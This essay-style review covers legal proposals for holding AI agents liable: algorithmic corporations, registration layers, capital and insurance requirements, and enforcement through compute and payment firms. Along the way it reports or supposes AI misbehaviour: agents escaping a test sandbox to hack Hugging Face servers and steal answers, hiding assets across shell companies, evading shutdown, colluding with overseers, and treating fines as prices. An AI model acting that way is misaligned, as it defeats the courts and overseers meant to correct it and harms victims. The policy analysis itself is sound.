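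### Finding the agent and the person behind it

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support Milei's general idea but think his bill leaves out the hardest part, working out which AI caused the harm. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents had used a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest say they stayed within the user's instructions. Until investigators know which agent did it, a court can't decide whether its user, its developer or someone else should pay.

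Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an act legally counts as the A-corp's only with that certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions on to other AIs. An injured person can then trace an act to the A-corp and, through a register, to its owners.

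Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AIs directly, because owners can't watch everything their agents do. Whatever an agent's goals, it needs resources such as computing power. If the A-corp owns those resources, a court can take them away, and the AI manager has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps whose agents work at cross-purposes will run out of money and dissolve, leaving the ones that respond sensibly to penalties. This is untested, since no A-corp exists yet.

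*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, applies the same reasoning to article 14 of the Argentine bill, which makes an automated company pay for harm that its agents cause. The post welcomes that rule but finds no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners in the bill, so a victim may not be able to tell which company to sue. It calls the required word in the company's name "a label, not a leash". Milei had written in the Financial Times that ultimate owners would have to be disclosed.

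Cowen's point about crypto is a serious problem for the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues write that an agent outside an A-corp "cannot hold property". That may be legally correct, but an agent with a crypto wallet can still buy computing power from anyone who accepts stablecoins, and a court can't easily seize the wallet without the key. The A-corp would therefore restrain only agents whose suppliers and customers insist on dealing with registered companies. Arbel and colleagues think many customers will insist, because they will want someone to sue. But they don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and propose mandatory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare.

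The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Cowen quotes the abstract of her paper in the Marginal Revolution post *Governing agentic AI*. He neither endorses nor disputes it, and adds only that social science "now has new frontiers" and that he hopes it blossoms.

Personhood isn't enough, in her view, because nonhuman legal persons have always acted through people. The law has recognized such persons for two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas* to corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Each had human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An agent with nobody behind it has no such officeholder. If the law simply declared it a person, a victim could name it in a lawsuit but would have no representative to answer the suit, no assets to claim and no way to stop the agent.

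Rajagopalan argues that personhood isn't necessary either. Sometimes one firm both builds and deploys an agent, sometimes the developer and deployer are separate but known, and sometimes neither can be identified, as with Cowen's ownerless bots. She tests five legal doctrines (agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability) and finds that all of them fail in the last case, because each needs a responsible party and the law lacks a way to find one.

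She proposes six layers of rules, which she assembles from the regimes for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers:

- registration
- identification
- verification
- financial responsibility
- lifecycle traceability
- suspension

Together, Rajagopalan's layers are meant to let the authorities find a responsible party, make it pay and stop the agent. In the publisher's case, the first three would presumably show who stood behind the translation service, and the fourth would ensure there was money for damages. Despite the disagreement over personhood, the scheme is much like the A-corp, which also depends on a register and an identifiable human. The main difference is that Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to respond to penalties themselves, while Rajagopalan's layers trace responsibility back to a human.

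Both proposals have trouble with an agent that nobody owns, because nobody has a reason to register it. Port authorities can turn away an unregistered ship, and the closest equivalent for an agent is probably the company that sells it computing power. Registration would then work about as well as that company's checks on its customers.

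## The 2026 essay on making untethered agents hold capital

In their August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson assume that there will be AI agents that nobody has registered and nobody answers for. They ask whether legally requiring these agents to hold capital would improve their behavior at any given level of alignment. An agent might act more carefully if a court could seize its assets. They took the idea from bank regulation, where capital requirements mean that shareholders lose their own money first when loans go bad. They call the essay an exploratory test, not a recommendation.

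### Agents with nobody to sue

Cowen and Pearson call an agent untethered if there is "no meaningful or actionable way" to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. They contrast such agents with the OpenAI agents that, in July 2026, escaped their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Hugging Face would know whom to sue, because OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test.

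An agent can become untethered when its owner deliberately releases it, dies or disappears. Its creator may also live in a country such as North Korea, beyond the reach of other countries' courts. Agents also create further agents, and developers modify and merge models, until nobody can sensibly connect the latest agent with the maker of the original. An agent that has an owner also counts as untethered if the owner is a shell company with no money to pay a claim.

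Cowen and Pearson also doubt that blaming the user is always fair. Thousands of people run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own computers with much the same settings. If one of these agents does serious damage, luck alone might decide which user pays. The law already allows this in some cases. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, is generally liable if it escapes and hurts a neighbor, however good the cage was. If legislators treated agents the same way, victims would in many cases have someone to sue. But that would not help them if the owner was dead, abroad or penniless.

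Cowen and Pearson argue that money can restrain an untethered agent only if the agent has a persistent identity, values money highly and faces a legal system that can take its assets.

### Punishing whatever made the decision

An agent is roughly a script that repeatedly calls a language model. The script can switch models, several scripts can share one model, and each can have its own memory, so it is hard to say which of these a court should fine. The A-corp avoids the question by making a company liable for anything signed with its key. But the liability may then not fall on the combination of model, code and memory that made the decision. Cowen and Pearson call this the incidence problem.

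Fines deter ordinary companies because managers and shareholders lose money when a court punishes the company, but an untethered agent's company has no such people.

Suppose the translation service that copied a publisher's book operates through a company with $50,000. The publisher wins its case and the court takes the money. If the software has already copied its memory and customer list to a second company, it can keep operating with its remaining money. Arbel and colleagues think splitting a business into separate companies is costly, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Cowen and Pearson are less sure, because an agent may have no internal operations for the split to disrupt.

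They conclude that the law needs to make an agent depend on a single legal structure for the resources it seeks, but doesn't need to settle what an agent is. A compulsory deposit helps because software that abandons a company also loses the deposit.

### Whether an agent would mind losing money

Cowen and Pearson expect agents to value money, mainly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. They also expect money to remain hard enough to earn that agents keep caring about it, because competition among agents will lower the price of what they sell and raise the price of computing power.

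The essay's extreme case is an agent that only wants to study Proust but still has to buy computing power, so that "less capital is less compute is less Proust." This shows that every agent needs some money, but not that every fine would matter to it. If the agent had saved enough for two centuries of computing, losing half would change little for a long time.

An agent might also edit its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it, much as governments refuse to negotiate with kidnappers so that kidnapping becomes pointless. Cowen and Pearson think this would be hard to sustain, because an agent that gave up most of its wealth might be unable to pursue its goals.

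Experiments so far give little sign that language models work harder for money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Offering pay for correct answers had no detectable effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five older models that a task would earn them $1,000. The models reported more motivation and chose that task more often over an alternative, but did not consistently do it better.

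The finding about choice is more relevant here. Money can't improve the performance of a model that is already doing its best, but a capital requirement only has to change which acts an agent chooses. However, the money was only promised verbally, to models that had nothing to spend it on. Nobody seems to have published a test of an agent that pays for its own computing and can lose real savings.

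### Enforcement through the firms agents deal with

A court has to trace an act to an agent before it can take the agent's money. Cowen and Pearson therefore want agents to register and to present credentials when they act. Because untethered agents have no owner to register them, the pressure to register has to come from their suppliers and customers. Cowen and Pearson borrow Rajagopalan's comparison with a stateless ship, which lawful providers may refuse to serve, and suggest that providers start by refusing computing power. The law could also make anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for its conduct.

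James Broughel, who replied to the essay on Substack, points out that the requirement would fall on these other parties. He defends that approach despite Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended it in 2017. Broughel thinks the operation was wrong because it targeted lawful businesses without a statute, not because it worked through intermediaries, and that an open law against conduct nobody defends would be different. But a registration rule is broader, because it would cut off the Proust reader for being unregistered even if the agent had never harmed anyone.

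He also proposes a small fee on every agent transaction, which compute providers and payment processors would collect. Like a penny charge on email, it would barely affect normal users but would add up for anyone sending millions of messages. Experience with x402 offers some support, since daily payments fell sharply when the dominant facilitator began charging. But a one-cent fee would add a third to the price of a three-cent record, and a fee that small wouldn't discourage an agent that can do great harm in one transaction.

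Payment firms could help govern AI agents as well as collect fees. Denton argued this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. A few networks carry most payments, and they already monitor and block some under money-laundering and sanctions laws. Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping what agents can spend and preparing powers to cut them off in high-risk situations. Regulators could relax these limits later if the fears proved overstated. His approach requires less of the agent than Cowen and Pearson's, because a spending cap works even on an agent that doesn't care about money, as long as it needs to pay for something.

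All these checks leave gaps. An agent may run on private hardware, use stolen credentials or find a provider that doesn't comply. It could also pay someone to open an account for it, and that person may have no money for victims to claim. An agent that must post capital to register also has to borrow it or earn it outside the system first. Cowen and Pearson expect most agents to register anyway, since they can't safely use unregistered wealth to buy property or enforce contracts. But they admit that the rules would mostly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with."

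Broughel replies that this is true of all regulation. Banks keep their know-your-customer rules even though criminals use false identities and shell companies, because the rules improve behavior at the margin. Partial coverage prevents a lot of harm if most of it comes from careless but compliant agents, but it could miss most of the harm if a few malicious agents cause it, as Cowen and Pearson fear they might.

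### Crypto as wealth that courts can't reach

In 2023 Cowen presented crypto as a way for agents without bank accounts to take part in the economy. In the 2026 essay, he and Pearson treat it mainly as a way for an agent to keep wealth out of a court's reach. They again raise the possibility that agents will issue their own currencies, and they are not sure the police could trace them.

They answer that agents still need computing power, hardware and energy, which people sell for human money. An agent currency is worthless unless its holder can convert it into these things. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), similarly argues that such currencies would have to connect with existing markets. Denton expects the exchanges between crypto and ordinary currency to remain useful control points.

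But an agent doesn't have to convert its crypto itself. If a compute provider accepts stablecoins, the exchange that later converts them to dollars checks the provider's identity and may learn nothing about the agent. So conversion helps the authorities only if providers have to check their own customers.

Denton thinks stablecoin issuers are likely to become control points, and Circle can already freeze USDC in a particular wallet. Since x402 payers use USDC almost exclusively, the money that agents spend today is easier for a court to reach than Bitcoin would be. An agent could move its savings into Bitcoin to avoid seizure, but it would then be exposed to Bitcoin's price swings.

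### How much capital is enough

An agent can be registered and within legal reach but still have too few assets for liability to deter it adequately. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that liability deters people only up to the value of their assets. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an act gains an agent $100,000, which it keeps whatever happens, and has a 10% chance of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, five times the gain. If investigators always trace the harm, the agent expects to lose 10% of its assets, so fear of seizure deters it only if it holds more than $1 million. If they trace the harm half the time, it must hold more than $2 million. In general:

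*assets needed = gain ÷ (chance of harm × chance of tracing it)*

If investigators trace the harm less than one time in five, the agent would need more than $5 million at stake to be deterred. A court that awards only compensation won't take more than that, so no capital requirement would be enough.

An agent can also weaken the threat by splitting its money among companies. With $2.1 million in one company and a 50% chance of being traced, it expects to lose $105,000 and avoids the act. If it splits the money equally among three companies and acts through one of them, it expects to lose only $35,000.

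Acting quickly has a similar effect. Suppose the agent keeps the $2.1 million together but commits ten such acts at once, with independent risks. It gains $1 million, and the chance that investigators trace at least one harm to it is about 40%, so it expects to lose about $843,000. The first successful claim would take all its capital, leaving nothing for later claims to take. A requirement that deters a single act may therefore fail against an agent that can perform many before a court responds.

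Raising the requirement also has drawbacks. Cowen and Pearson observe that if US banks had to meet an 80% capital requirement, much lending would move to less regulated firms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that asset requirements also exclude some people whose activity is worth the risk. If the act in the example yielded a gain of $700,000, the gain would exceed the expected harm, but a $1 million requirement would still exclude an agent with $300,000. In Shavell's model, the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

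### Insurance and the problem of a clean record

The law lets drivers buy insurance instead of keeping enough cash to pay for a five-car pileup. Cowen and Pearson suggest that agents might likewise need coverage before they can do anything risky, perhaps even before they buy computing power. Coverage would probably have to be compulsory. In Shavell's 1986 example, seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 could not have paid anyway, which gives that person little reason to buy it voluntarily.

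Insurance can deter an agent that has few assets if the insurer can see what the agent does. In the example, a fair premium for the act that earns the agent $100,000 would be 10% of $5 million, or $500,000, so the agent would lose money by going ahead. If the insurer can't see the act, the premium doesn't rise when the agent goes ahead, and the insurer pays for the harm. Shavell's 2005 paper finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it, but that a simple asset requirement may work better when they can't. Insurers could examine an agent's logs and test results, but Cowen and Pearson think estimating risk from them would be hard. A capable agent might also find harmful conduct that the contract doesn't exclude.

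Insurers also rely on past claims, so insurance fails if an agent can shed its record. Suppose 90 careful agents each cause an expected $1,000 of damage a year and 10 reckless ones each cause $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge every agent $5,900. If records last, the careful agents' premiums eventually fall toward $1,000 and the reckless ones' rise toward $50,000. But if a reckless agent can return under a new identity after every claim, it keeps paying $5,900, and honest newcomers pay for the damage. Deductibles and higher premiums after a claim help only if they still apply to whatever made the decision when it changes identity.

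### Which agents would behave better

Cowen and Pearson expect capital to work best on agents that are already mostly aligned. Such an agent may occasionally take a dangerous shortcut to finish a task, and a fine could deter it much as a speeding ticket deters an otherwise law-abiding driver. An imperfectly aligned agent may behave unpredictably in situations its training didn't cover. Financial penalties could give it a separate reason to follow the rules, though they are more likely to prevent accidents than deliberate evasion. Cowen and Pearson doubt that capital would improve a misaligned agent's behavior.

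Seized assets could compensate victims even if the threat of seizure didn't change how agents behave. Shipping law already lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is unknown or insolvent. But money is a poor remedy for some harms, such as the publication of a client's psychiatric records.

Cowen and Pearson also worry that agents could treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found this effect in some of the twelve models it tested. The models chose suppliers for a company under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%.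 With a likely fine of $7,200, compliance returned to 100%.

Five of the twelve models always complied with the command, even when the fine was small. But when the prompt only described the regulation, the same fine cut compliance by one of those five, Grok 4.1 Fast, from 60% to 8%. This suggests that a small penalty can lead to less compliance than no penalty. The employer would have paid these fines, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would protect its own money.

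The best evidence for Cowen and Pearson's idea comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of models ran competing firms that sold the same two products. Without enforcement, the firms often divided the market between them, and a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. When a monitoring program imposed warnings, then fines, then suspensions, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. But the researchers told the models to maximize profit, whereas Cowen and Pearson have to assume that agents will want money, and a fined firm could not reopen under a new name.

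Other experiments are less encouraging. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town did not change the behavior of the agents that received them, though the study used only one model and one agent prompted to create conflict committed most of the crimes. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four players decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot each round. When people can punish each other, they contribute about twelve more tokens in the final round than when they can't. The models contributed slightly less when they could punish each other, and they tended to punish the wrong players.

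### Wealth, overseers and the threat of shutdown

Cowen and Pearson worry more about the effect of capital across a large population of agents, where those that pursue money most ruthlessly may end up with most of it and the power it buys. Cowen seemed less concerned about this in his 2023 column on tax. He and Pearson now hope that reputation will restrain such agents, since people usually build wealth by dealing with the same partners repeatedly. Reputation again requires agents to keep the same identity.

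Refusing to let agents own anything could also be dangerous. Cowen and Pearson cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that an agent with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them would have reason to disempower people before they shut it down.

Enforcement is another problem because agents can act far faster than human courts can investigate, so AI systems would have to do much of the policing. These overseers might protect their own interests if they hold capital, or collude with the agents they judge if they don't. A weaker model might miss what a stronger one is doing, but a model strong enough to police the others could itself be a threat. The scheme therefore requires a small group of well-aligned AI systems before it can restrain the rest, though people could test that group more thoroughly than millions of unknown agents.

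The law could also threaten to shut an agent down. Milei argues that an agent that values its survival will fear bankruptcy. Cowen and Pearson reply that it might abandon the bankrupt company and take what resources it can. They also compare shutdown to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose ten of 1,000 dangerous agents can evade shutdown, and each attempt removes 95% of the others. After two attempts, two or three vulnerable agents remain, along with all ten evaders, which can then copy themselves.

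Cowen and Pearson prefer fines partly because a fined agent still has a future within the system and a reason to obey the law, while an agent facing certain shutdown has nothing left to lose. But they acknowledge in a footnote that taking all of an agent's money can amount to shutting it down, because it can no longer buy computing power. This would happen often, since any claim larger than an agent's assets takes everything, as in the earlier example of an agent with $2.1 million facing a $5 million claim. A court could let the agent keep enough to keep running, much as bankruptcy law lets people keep basic possessions, but the agent would then have less at stake and need more capital to begin with.
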